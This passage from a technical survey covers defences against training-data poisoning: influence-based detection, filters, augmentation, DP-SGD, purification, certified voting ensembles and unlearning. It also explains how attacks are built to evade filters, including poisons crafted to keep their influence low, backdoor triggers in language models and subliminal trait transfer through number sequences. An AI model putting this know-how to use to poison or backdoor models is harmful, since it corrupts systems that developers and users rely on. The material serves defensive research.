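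For a language model with 125 million weights, $H$ has about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ entries, so software has to approximate the product without building the matrix. The derivation also assumes that the loss is convex and that training has reached its single lowest point, and neither assumption holds for a deep network. The TracIn method avoids the Hessian by saving the weights at several points during training and summing the dot products of the two gradients at those points.

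Hammoudeh and Lowd found that both kinds of estimate can fail on an easy case. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 pictures plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". These networks labelled every new zero "aeroplane", while networks trained without the zeros split them almost evenly between the two labels. The 150 examples were clearly responsible, yet none of the estimates consistently ranked them in the top five. Influence functions gave the highest scores to pictures of frogs.

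Every example's gradient contains a factor that shrinks as the network learns the example. For cross-entropy this factor is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the example's label. If the network is 99.99% sure of a poison and 90% sure of an ordinary picture, the factor is a thousand times smaller for the poison. Training on one poison also helps the network learn similar ones, so a successful group of poisons ends up with low losses and looks unimportant when examples are judged by their gradients.

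The remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this renormalisation. Applied to the version of TracIn that compares all the training examples at each saved point, it gives

$$\text{GAS}(z_i,z_t)=\sum_{s}\frac{\alpha_s}{b}\,\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\ell(z_i;\theta_s),\;\nabla_\theta\ell(z_t;\theta_s)\big)$$

where $\theta_s$ are the weights saved at point $s$, $\alpha_s$ is the step size there and $b$ is the number of examples in a training batch. The cosine is the one that gradient matching maximises for the poisons as a group, so an attacker who uses that method leaves behind what this score measures. Its top-ranked examples in the experiment were consistently zeros. In a variant, they divide the gradient of each layer by its own length. In one network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more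 than half of the gradient's length.

### Identifying the target

The methods so far require the defender to know the target. Hammoudeh and Lowd also use influence to find the target. A poisoned prediction depends heavily on a small group of training examples, while most predictions depend a little on each of many examples.

The defender lists the inputs worth protecting. For each input, the method computes the influence of every training example, subtracts the median, and divides by a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect. It then ranks the inputs by their κ-th highest score. If κ is 10, a stop sign targeted by 50 poisoned examples might have a tenth-highest score of 8. An ordinary sign with one near-duplicate in the training set might have a highest score of 9 but a tenth-highest score of only 3, so it ranks lower. An attack that needs fewer than κ poisoned examples is much harder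 to find.

Once the defender has a suspected target, the method removes the training examples whose scores exceed a cutoff, retrains the network and checks how it labels the target. It repeats these steps until the network no longer gives the target the infected label, which guarantees the reported attack success rate of 0%. To judge the method, readers need to know how many clean examples it removes and whether it identifies the right target.

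Two of the four attacks in the evaluation used unmodified inputs. One was Convex Polytope on CIFAR-10, with 50 poisons in a fine-tuning set of 25,000. The method removed 65% of the poisons and 0.02% of the clean images (about five), and accuracy didn't change. Peri and colleagues' filter removed 4.3% of the clean images against the same attack. The second attack was on a model that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, with 50 poisons among about 67,000 examples. The method removed over 99% of these poisons and 0.02% of the clean text. It ranked the target first almost every time in the text experiment and about three-quarters of the time in the image experiment.

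Hammoudeh and Lowd also built an attack against their own method. They crafted the Convex Polytope poisons both to fool the network and to keep the poisons' estimated influence low. The target's average rank rose only from 1.16 to 1.28, and a standard measure of how well the method ranks poisons above clean examples fell from 0.73 to 0.68. This is better evidence than the other filters have, but limited computer memory restricted the attack to 40 poisons and four practice networks, and an attacker with more of both might do better.

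Hammoudeh and Lowd say the method may fail when there are too few poisons, when there are so many that they no longer stand out (10% of the data, for example), or when the poisons are no more influential than clean examples. The method is also limited by the list of inputs it is given to check. A face-recognition company can include its customers' faces, but it has no photograph of an intruder who has arranged to pass as one of them. It can investigate that target only after the intruder has tried to get in. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs a gradient for every training example at each saved point. For large models, Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest ranking the inputs with the final weights alone and then examining only the top tenth in full.

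### Attacks designed to pass a filter

Most of the results above come from attacks that were not designed to evade the filter. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, show how much this can matter. They tested five common ways of finding anomalous training data: distance from the class centre, distance from the class centre along the line joining two class centres, high loss, distance from the main directions in which the data vary, and distance from the nearest neighbours. The defender discarded the most anomalous 5% of each class, and the attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data.

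Older attacks failed against these five filters. The new attacks raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's error from 12% to 29%, whichever filter the defender used.

Part of the method is to put the poisons close together. Each poison then has near neighbours, and its loss is also low because a model is more likely to fit a group than a single stray example. Koh and colleagues prove that this crowding need not weaken the attack for two common linear classifiers with two classes. If the filter accepts a fixed convex set of points for each class, an attacker can use copies of just two poisons, one per class, to produce any weights that many different poisons could produce. The attacker can add random noise to the copies in case the defender removes duplicates.

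Class centres are harder to fool, because 3% of the data can barely move them. For filters that use them, the attacker searches only among points that the filter would accept. One version first picks decoy weights $\theta_d$, which make many errors on test data but fit the clean training data fairly well, and then looks for poisons that satisfy

$$\sum_{\text{clean}}\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta_d)+\sum_{\text{poison}}\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\theta_d)=0$$

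When the gradients cancel in this way, training will find the decoy weights. This version took 27 seconds to raise the spam detector's error to 17%, while one that improved the poisons step by step with the inverse Hessian took 286 minutes.

These are availability attacks, mostly on linear classifiers, and the attacker knew both the clean training data and the test set. The attacks did little harm to a classifier of handwritten ones and sevens, whose classes are easy to separate. The experiments therefore leave open whether an attacker could get a single-target attack past Deep k-NN or EPIC. But they show that a filter can stop every existing attack and still fail against a new one, so a high detection rate deserves little trust if nobody has tried to evade the filter.

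Poisons that evade one filter can be easier to catch with another. Packing poisons together helps against EPIC and against a neighbour vote with too small a *k*, but it leaves a tight group whose influence on the target is easy to see. Spreading the same effect over many weaker poisons lowers the influence of each but requires a larger poison budget. A defender might exploit this tension by combining filters.

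### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter has to find some difference between poisoned examples and clean ones, and experiments on language models suggest that this can be very hard. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. The numbers contained no reference to cats, but the second model sometimes named cats as its favourite animal and answered in a cat-lover's style. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. Other researchers found it in a version of Gemma 3.

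If an attacker used this effect on purpose, someone reading the training examples would find only numbers, so searching for the planted word would also fail. Looking for outliers would probably fail too, because every example comes from the same source and none need differ much from the rest. Influence estimates could in principle trace the trait to the examples that caused it, since the numbers must have changed the weights. But the effect may be spread thinly over thousands of examples, and Hammoudeh and Lowd's method works worst in that case.

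The risk may depend on the training method. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, and task-level poisoning in *PoisonForge* also succeeded far more often with LoRA than with full training. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results on its models can't show whether the method matters. A defender can still check where the data came from. Numbers written by an unknown model carry a risk that nobody can detect by inspecting them, and a developer can decline to train on them.

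## Training methods that limit what poisoned examples can do

A developer can weaken the poison during training without knowing which examples are poisoned. Some methods disturb the images so that crafted perturbations stop working, and others limit how much any one example can change the model. Both kinds treat all examples alike, so they also interfere with learning from clean data and usually lower accuracy. EPIC differs because it evaluates each example and drops those with isolated gradients.

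### Strong data augmentation

Data augmentation alters training images at random each time the network sees them. Gradient matching can survive the usual flips and crops. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested stronger kinds:

- Mixup blends two or more images and blends their labels in the same proportions. A picture that is 70% ship and 30% frog gets the label "ship" with weight 0.7 and "frog" with weight 0.3.
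- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels by area.
- Cutout blacks out a rectangle and keeps the label.
- MaxUp makes several altered versions of an image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

Mixup trains the network to change its output gradually along the line between any two training images, which makes it harder for poisoned examples to create a small region around the target that the network mislabels.

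Borgnia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 after a gradient-matching attack had altered 1% of the images, changing pixel values by up to 16 out of 255. The attacker made the poisons using a network trained in the ordinary way for the basic attack, and one trained with the same augmentation as the victim's for the adaptive attack.

| Augmentation | Success of basic attack | Success of adaptive attack | Accuracy |
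|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

The title's claim of no accuracy tradeoff holds only for the milder settings, and an attacker who knew about the milder defenses still succeeded at least 60% of the time. MaxUp gave much better protection but lowered accuracy by six points. The success rates are averages over 20 runs, so the standard error is about 11 points near 60% and the ranking of the milder methods is uncertain. CutMix may do better than mixup against the adaptive attack because the attacker can't predict which part of a poison will survive, whereas mixup leaves the whole perturbation in the blended image, only fainter.

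### Clipped and noised gradients

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, is a training method designed to keep a model from revealing its training data. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $B$ examples in a batch, shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, and adds random noise to the sum:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\alpha}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)}+\text{noise}\right)$$

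The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, proposed DP-SGD as a defence because they found that poisons tend to have longer gradients than clean examples. In one test on shopping records, the poison's gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as a clean example's under ordinary training, and 1.1 times as long under DP-SGD.

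Clipping worked well against a single feature-collision poison. On the shopping records, it cut the attack success rate from 47% to 9%, while the classifier lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On pictures of clothing, the attack succeeded only 1.3% of the time, and the classifier lost 4% of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost almost half its accuracy. A setting with added noise protected the network about as well, with a 15% loss of accuracy. These losses are shares of the original accuracy, so a network that starts at 80% and loses 15% ends at 68%.

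When the attacker could use several poisons, the attack on the shopping records succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping limit that Hong and colleagues tried, although the average number of poisons needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4. The limit applies to each example separately, so $m$ poisons in a batch whose gradients point the same way can still push the weights by up to $mC$. If $C$ is 1 and a poison's gradient has length 7, clipping reduces its effect by six-sevenths, so seven such poisons together have the same effect as one unclipped poison.

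Noise makes the attack harder, but adding more poisons can overcome it too. Over $T$ training steps, the poisons' contributions add up to as much as $TmC$. The noise points in a new direction at each step and partly cancels, so its total in any one direction grows only as $\sqrt{T}\,\sigma C$. Noise strong enough to hold the multi-poison attack to 7% reduced a linear classifier's accuracy by three-quarters.

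Gradient matching uses hundreds of poisoned examples and relies on the direction of their gradients, so clipping should do little against it. In Borgnia and colleagues' tests, the adaptive attack succeeded 86% of the time against DP-SGD with light noise. Heavier noise lowered the success rate to 40%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 82%.

Differential privacy also comes with a mathematical guarantee, and it weakens with the number of poisons for a similar reason. Training is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The outcome can be that the trained network gives the infected label to the target. An attacker who changes $k$ examples can be thought of as changing them one at a time, and each change multiplies the limit by another $e^{\varepsilon}$:

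$$P(\text{infected label}\mid k\text{ poisons})\;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,P(\text{infected label}\mid\text{clean data})$$

This is a special case of a theorem in Ma, Zhu and Hsu's *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019). Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and a network trained on clean data has a 5% chance of giving the target that label. One poisoned example can raise the chance to at most 5.5%, and ten can raise it to at most 13.6%. With 30, the limit exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. Hong and colleagues also chose their settings without regard to how much privacy those settings provided, so the protection they measured may not come with a useful guarantee.

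Ma and colleagues attacked differentially private versions of two linear models. In one test, the model classified orthopaedic patients' spines as normal or abnormal, and the attacker tried to make it classify ten similar abnormal patients as normal. The attack worked when the attacker could alter up to 100 of the 310 records. In all the experiments, the attacks did less damage than the theorem allows, so either differential privacy protects better than the theorem guarantees or stronger attacks exist.

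### Training on poisons made during training

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to defend against poisoning. Their method makes new poisons for each batch and trains the network to resist them:

1. Split the batch at random. About three-quarters of the images act as poisons and the rest as targets.
2. Pick a false label for the targets, namely the commonest label among the images acting as poisons.
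3. Run five steps of gradient matching on those images, so that training on them would push the targets towards the false label.
4. Train on both groups with the labels they had at the start.

The network therefore learns the correct answer for the targets from the same batch that contains an attack on them. Five steps are enough because the defender can use the network's current weights, which an attacker has to guess.

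Geiping and colleagues let the attacker prepare the poisons on a network trained with the same defence. When networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the defence cut the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to zero and that of MetaPoison from 70% to 10%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the zero is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%. The defence still reduced the attack's success when the attacker altered 10% of the training data, all 5,000 images of one class, to change one prediction.

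They describe the loss of accuracy when training from scratch as mild. The next table gives figures for transfer learning, where the victim retrains only the last layer. The attacker uses Bullseye Polytope with a budget of 1%.

| Training method | Attack success | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 92.0% | 8 min |
| Random noise on the images | 90% | 90.5% | 9 min |
| DP-SGD, strongest noise tested | 85% | 69.8% | 8 min |
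| Ordinary adversarial training, limit of 8 per pixel value | 5% | 77.8% | 42 min |
| Training on new poisons, 25% of each batch | 90% | 91.2% | 31 min |
| Training on new poisons, 50% of each batch | 70% | 89.8% | 35 min |
| Training on new poisons, 75% of each batch | 10% | 88.6% | 40 min |

The method lowers accuracy by about three points, takes five times as long to train, and works only when it uses a large share of each batch. In the same test, spectral signatures and activation clustering stopped every attack in 7 to 9 minutes with almost no loss of accuracy. However, Geiping and colleagues set those filters to remove the exact number of poisons, which a real defender would not know. Filtering is still a strong alternative when many poisons cluster around a target in a fixed feature space. The case for training on new poisons is stronger when the developer trains from scratch, because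 the poisons may not cluster that way.

The defended network assigns feature-collision poisons near the target to the target's class, as if they were mislabelled. Much of this resistance lies in the early layers. When Geiping and colleagues trained a base network with the defence and then retrained its last layer on poisoned data without the defence, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. A company that publishes networks for others to adapt could therefore partly protect its users by training those networks with the defence.

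### Added noise and purification

The few gradient-matching poisons that affect the target depend on a precise pixel pattern. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, 2022) found that each effective poison lies in a small, sharp region of high training loss. A slight change to its pixels alters its gradient considerably, so noise can break the match with the target's gradient. But noise strong enough to do this everywhere would also damage the features the network needs.

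Their solution is to find noise that each image can tolerate. After about five passes through the training data, the method solves the following problem for each image $x_i$:

$$\epsilon_i=\arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\zeta}\; D_{KL}\big(F_\theta(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,F_\theta(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|\epsilon\|_2$$

The first term measures how much the noise changes the network's probabilities. The second rewards larger noise, and $\zeta$ caps the change to any pixel value. The solution puts as much noise as allowed on the parts of the image where the network is robust and none on the sensitive parts. A perturbation hidden in a sensitive part would survive this, so the method also adds a small amount of new random noise to the whole image at every training step.

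The noise is computed after five passes because earlier noise would fit a decision boundary that has not yet formed, and waiting much longer might let the attack succeed first. Liu and colleagues report that the method made gradient matching, Bullseye Polytope and feature collision ineffective with only a slight drop in accuracy. Noise computed with one architecture also protected models with other architectures, so a developer can reuse it.

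They also argue that adaptive attacks will fail because an attacker would have to account for a prohibitive number of random noise patterns. However, an attacker could average over a sample of these patterns, as gradient matching already does with crops and flips. The averaging should be harder for random pixel noise, which has many more independent variations than cropping, but the number of variations alone does not show that it is impossible.

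Purification replaces each training image with a cleaned copy. Methods such as PureGen make the copy by passing the image through a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic pictures. Diffusion models, for example, learn to remove noise from pictures, so a defender can cover the attacker's perturbation with noise and have the model restore a natural-looking image.

*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) uses a different kind of generative model, which encodes the image as entries from a finite codebook of visual patterns and rebuilds it from them. The codebook has no exact entry for a carefully tuned perturbation. The reported attack success rates are 0% to 1.64%, with accuracies of 91% to 95%. The method needs only one pass through the network per image and is about 50 times faster than diffusion purification. However, if a purifier always returns the same output for an image, an attacker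 with a copy of the purifier can test which perturbations survive.

Purification also requires a generative model that the defender can trust, and someone has to train it. *ECLIPSE* (2024) assumes that the defender has only a few clean images, enlarges that set and trains a diffusion model on it. The method withstood an adaptive attack designed by its developers. It is designed against poisons that lower overall accuracy, so its results do not show how well it would defend against attacks on a single target.

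### Why false labels survive some of these methods

Friendly noise and purification cannot help against examples that are simply mislabelled. If an attacker labels an ordinary picture of a stop sign "speed limit", the image contains no perturbation for these methods to destroy. After treatment it is still a recognisable stop sign with a false label, so the network learns the false association. Training on new poisons doesn't help either, because it keeps the dataset's labels.

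Mixup makes individual examples harder to memorise, so it can help when false labels are rare among similar images. It won't help if every picture of the target class has the same false label, as the aeroplanes do in Guo and colleagues' traffic-sign dataset, because blending an aeroplane with a yield sign still teaches the network that the result is partly a speed-limit sign.

Clipping limits the influence of mislabelled examples in the same way as any others. Hong and colleagues tested it on a linear classifier that distinguishes dresses from coats, using randomly mislabelled examples equal to 40% of the clean data. The classifier lost 1.1% of its accuracy with clipping and 2.8% without it. However, random mistakes partly cancel out, while an attacker who relabels a whole class pushes the network repeatedly in one direction.

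### A vote among separately trained models

The protection measured so far depends on which attack the researchers tried. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a guarantee that covers every attack within a stated budget. The developer splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote on every input.

The guarantee requires that adding or removing one example affect only one classifier. The method therefore assigns each image to a part by a rule that depends on that image alone. Levine and Feizi add up its pixel values, divide by $k$ and use the remainder. If they assigned images to parts in order, one extra image could shift all those after it into different parts. They also sort the images within each part and fix the random seed, so training on the same part always produces the same classifier.

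Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning label $c$ and $n_{c'}$ the number for the runner-up $c'$. One added or removed example changes one part, and so at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from $c$ to $c'$, which narrows the lead by two. After $r$ changes, $c$ still wins if

$$n_c-r\;\ge\; n_{c'}+r+1$$

and the largest number of changes that certainly leaves the answer intact is

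$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-n_{c'}-1}{2}\right\rfloor$$

The 1 accounts for a tie that would go to the runner-up. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the lower-numbered label, so the 1 is unnecessary when the winner has the lower number.

Suppose 50 classifiers classify an image of a stop sign, and 31 vote "stop" while 12 vote "speed limit". The certificate is (31 − 12 − 1)/2 = 9. Nine changes could at worst make the count 22 to 21, so "stop" would still win, but a tenth could reverse the result. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because the attacker in effect removes the original from one part of the training data and adds the new version to another. The certificate therefore covers nine added images but only four altered ones.

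The guarantee holds even though the defender has only the votes of classifiers that may already be poisoned. If the poisoned set gives a certificate of nine, up to nine changes to that set cannot alter the ensemble's answer. Undoing the attack is one such set of changes if the attacker made at most nine, so the ensemble gives the same answer it would have given without the attack. That answer may still be wrong, because clean classifiers can also vote for a wrong answer.

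This derivation does not depend on what the input looks like or how the attacker made the poisons, so the same count applies to an unmodified target, a mislabelled class or an image with a trigger. For a backdoor, the defender counts the votes on the image with the trigger in place. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee then protects the developer only if the trigger would not have fooled clean classifiers. For example, even an unpoisoned ensemble may misread a stop sign if a sticker hides most of it.

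### How much poison the guarantee covers

Using more classifiers allows a larger certificate, which can never exceed $k/2$, but leaves each classifier with less data to learn from. The table gives the number of added or removed images at which half of the test images are still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Certified changes for half the test images | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one classifier |
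|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

The digit classifiers tolerate changes equal to 0.8% of the training set because 20 to 50 images are enough to learn something useful about digits. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks exceed 90% accuracy, voting lowers accuracy by more than 20 points, and for half of the test images the certificate covers changes to less than 0.02% of the training set. The main computational burden is that the deployed system has to run all 50 CIFAR-10 classifiers on every input. Training them took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and a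 developer can train them in parallel.

A gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10 typically alters 500 images, and each altered image counts as two changes. To certify even one prediction against 1,000 changes, a developer would need at least 2,000 classifiers, each trained on about 25 images. The guarantee is also weaker against an attacker who can choose among several targets and picks one with a close vote. Inputs from outside the classifier's task, such as aeroplanes, are likely to be easy targets because nothing in clean training makes the classifiers agree on them.

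The vote may resist much larger attacks than the certificate guarantees, although the certificate alone cannot show this. The guarantee is based on the worst case, in which every poison lands in a different part and flips that part's vote in the attacker's favour. In real attacks, many poisons fail to do this.

Levine and Feizi obtained much larger certificates against an attacker who can change only labels. All the classifiers share features learned from the whole training set without its labels, and each uses only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, each had 50 labels and was right 76% of the time. The vote reached 89% accuracy, and half of the test images were certified against 392 changed labels. On traffic signs, the vote reached 96% accuracy, and half of the test images were certified against 176 changed labels. This would give real protection against someone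 who relabels an uncommon make of sign, but the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can also alter or add images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates for general attacks by using each example to train several classifiers, chosen according to a fixed pattern. One poisoned example can then affect several votes, but there are more votes in total, and the overlaps limit which combinations of classifiers an attacker can affect. If each classifier trains on as much data as before and each example is used in three of them, the developer has to train three times as many classifiers. Another variant, bagging, trains classifiers on random samples of the data and gives guarantees that hold with a stated probability.

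Better ways of splitting the data may bring little further improvement. If a learner needs $n$ examples to be accurate, a training set of $N$ examples is enough to train about $N/n$ such learners, and their vote can withstand at most about half that many changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defence can achieve, and partition votes that use the most data-efficient learner come within a constant factor of it. If the conjecture is right, large gains have to come from learners that need fewer examples. In the label-only results, for example, the shared features made 50 labels enough.

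### Carrying the methods over to language models

All the experiments above, including the 2025 work on purification, used image classifiers or small models of tabular data. None measured protection at the scale of the language models of 2025 and 2026, and some of the methods would transfer less readily than others. Friendly noise and image purification target small changes to pixels, whereas an attacker who poisons fine-tuning data writes the response openly. Rewording or cleaning such an example would help only if it removed the example's content.

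DP-SGD can be used on any model that learns from gradients, but clipping limits only the effect of each poisoned example, not the combined effect of several. *PoisonForge* uses ten poisoned examples that all teach the same association. DP-SGD also needs a separate gradient for each example, which increases the computation needed to train a large model.

If the developer used a partition vote and divided the 1,010 fine-tuning examples among 50 models, those ten examples would reach at most ten models. Each model would have only about 20 examples, fewer than the number of tasks in the dataset. The developer would also have no obvious way to count votes, because 50 models asked for a poem would write 50 different poems. The models could instead vote on each token in turn, adding the winner to a shared text. The certificate would then apply to each token as it applies to a label, but all 50 models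 would have to run for every token, and many votes would be close because a poem leaves many choices open.

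## Repairing a model that has already been poisoned

A developer has to choose protective training methods before training begins. Someone who discovers the poisoning later can train a new model, but this may be too expensive, and it is impossible without suitable data. They can instead change the weights of the existing model. Their options depend on whether they have clean data and a reference model, the poisoned dataset, or only the model's outputs.

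### With clean data and a reference model

Once PoisHygiene has flagged a label, Guo and colleagues repair the network using inputs crafted in the poisoned region. Let $y'$ be the infected label and $j$ any other label. For each $j$, the method looks for

$$x^*=\arg\min_x\; L_S(x,y')+c\,L_R(x,j)-d\,L_R(x,y')$$

where $L_S$ and $L_R$ are again the losses of the suspect network and the reference model. The first and last terms come from the detection search. The middle term moves the input towards something that the reference model recognises as $j$. The defender adjusts $c$ and $d$ until $L_S(x,y')$ and $L_R(x,j)$ are both below 0.01, so that each network is at least 99% sure of its answer and the two answers differ. In the traffic-sign network poisoned with aeroplanes, the suspect might label such an image "speed limit" while the reference model labels it "yield". The defender gives it the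 label "yield" and adds it to a retraining set.

The rest of that set is clean data equal to 10% of the original training set, with one crafted input for every five clean ones. For CIFAR-10, this means 5,000 clean images and 1,000 crafted ones. The repair therefore needs a substantial amount of clean, labelled data. Guo and colleagues retrain the network on the mixture for five iterations. The table shows the results for networks poisoned with mislabelled examples.

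| Dataset | Attack success before repair | After clean data alone | After clean data and crafted inputs | Accuracy before repair | After clean data alone | After clean data and crafted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 89.3% | 0.1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Clothing | 98.1% | 79.2% | 1.1% | 92.9% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| Traffic signs | 95.7% | 81.5% | 5.3% | 96.3% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
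| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 81.0% | 7.6% | 91.3% | 90.1% | 85.8% |

StingRay and feature collision gave similar results. Across all three attacks, the attack success rate fell from 95–100% to less than 8%, whereas retraining on clean data alone left it at 79% or more. The paper's text gives the largest accuracy loss as 3.92 percentage points, but its table shows 5.48 points for CIFAR-10 with mislabelled examples. Retraining on clean data alone lowered that network's accuracy by only 1.2 points, so most of the loss came from the crafted inputs.

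Clean data does little to repair the model because a clean set of traffic signs contains no aeroplanes to contradict the false label. The crafted inputs contradict it because they lie in the poisoned region and are labelled differently.

The attack success rate measures only whether the network still gives the infected label. A traffic-sign classifier has no correct label for an aeroplane, so the repaired network has to label it as some other sign. If the targets were stop signs, the defender would also want to know how many of them the network now labels "stop", which these experiments do not measure. The labels for the crafted inputs come from the reference model, so the repair can also pass that model's mistakes on to the suspect network.

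A defender can check the repair by running the detection test again. When Guo and colleagues planted nine backdoor triggers for one label, a single repair removed only some of them, and the test still flagged the label. Further rounds removed the rest. A network with several poisoned classes under one label might also need repeated repairs. The check is less useful for a single poisoned photograph, which the test would probably miss. If the defender knows which photograph it is, they can train the network on altered copies with the correct label. This should correct the known target but may not correct any others.

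### With the poisoned dataset

A defender who has the training data can try to find the poisoned examples and reverse their effect. Thota and Nilizadeh do this in three stages for models that summarise documents.

1. They fine-tune the model on the untrusted data and estimate each example's average influence on the model's loss over 1,000 clean documents. They use an approximation called DataInf, which avoids inverting the Hessian. The fifth of the examples with the largest influence, positive or negative, goes on to the next stage.
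2. They run four automatic checks on these examples. One flags a summary whose sentiment is the reverse of its document's, and another flags toxic language. The other two look for facts that the document doesn't support and for negative descriptions that fall mostly on one demographic group. An example that fails any check counts as poisoned.
3. They train the model to become worse at reproducing the flagged summaries.

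The last stage, called gradient ascent, moves the weights in the opposite direction to ordinary training:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\sum_{i\in\text{flagged}}\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

The loss on a summary has no upper limit, so this process would eventually ruin the model if nothing stopped it. Thota and Nilizadeh therefore take at most 50 small steps and test the model on clean documents every ten steps. If its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, has dropped below 95% of its original value, they go back to the previous version.

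Influence is a useful first filter. With 10% of the data poisoned, the top fifth of examples ranked by influence contained 71% to 86% of the poisoned ones, depending on the model and the attack, compared with 20% for a random selection. The paper's description of the method gives a higher range, 87% to 89%. After the behavioural checks, precision was 86% to 96% and recall was 84% to 94%.

The recall figures cannot describe the whole dataset. The checks examine only the top fifth, which for one model contained 71% of the examples poisoned for demographic bias, yet the reported recall was 84%. If recall was measured only on the poisoned examples in the top fifth, the pipeline found about 60% (0.71 × 0.84) of all the poisoned examples in that case, and about 80% in the best case.

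Thota and Nilizadeh report that unlearning restored normal behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average, while ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.004. It also largely reversed the poisoned models' tendency to copy sentences from the document. But they judge recovery with the same kinds of automatic check that they use to find the poison. If the sentiment classifier misses a certain kind of hostile summary, the pipeline leaves those examples untouched and may then count the model's hostile summaries as normal.

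They also tested attackers who try to evade the pipeline. When the attacker spread the poison evenly over examples of high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, but recovery only fell from 90.5% to 89.2%. When the attacker mixed all four kinds of poison, recovery was 90.8%. The paper's introduction gives a lower range for adaptive attacks, 78% to 82%. Two-thirds of the poison in the evenly spread attack had medium or low influence, so a recall of 73.8% over the whole dataset would again be hard to explain if the shortlist held only one-fifth of the examples.

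The checks cover every objective these attackers chose. But an attacker could poison the data so that summaries of news about one company leave out its product recalls. Those summaries would contain no false statements, toxic language, reversed sentiment or demographic bias. Even if influence analysis ranked these examples at the top, they would pass all four checks, and gradient ascent would not be applied to them. Thota and Nilizadeh describe influence as a signal that works for any objective, and they say unlearning reduces the effect of all poisoned examples. However, their procedure applies unlearning only to flagged examples, and they acknowledge that new attacks may need new checks.

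These examples may not even rank highly by influence. Influence is averaged over 1,000 documents, few of which are likely to mention the company, so examples that strongly affect those few may have little influence overall. The defender could apply gradient ascent to the whole top fifth without checking the examples, but at a poisoning rate of 10%, more than half of them would be clean. The pipeline is therefore best suited to broad attacks whose effects the defender can already name.

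### When the defender knows every poisoned example

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that unlearning methods often fail to repair a poisoned model even when given a complete list of the poisoned examples. They tested eight methods, allowing each up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. Some of the methods continue training on the remaining data, with or without added noise, or retrain only the last layers. Others use gradient ascent on the poisoned examples, alone or combined with ordinary training, or shrink the weights that matter most to those examples.

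The main tests poisoned 1.5% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 is 750 images. They covered four attacks:

- Gradient matching made a ResNet-18 network misclassify chosen, unmodified images.
- An availability attack lowered the accuracy of the same kind of network.
- A backdoor attack made GPT-2, a small language model, misjudge film reviews that contained a trigger word.
- A "Gaussian" attack added random noise to training examples for both models. It does no noticeable harm, but it leaves a trace that the researchers can measure.

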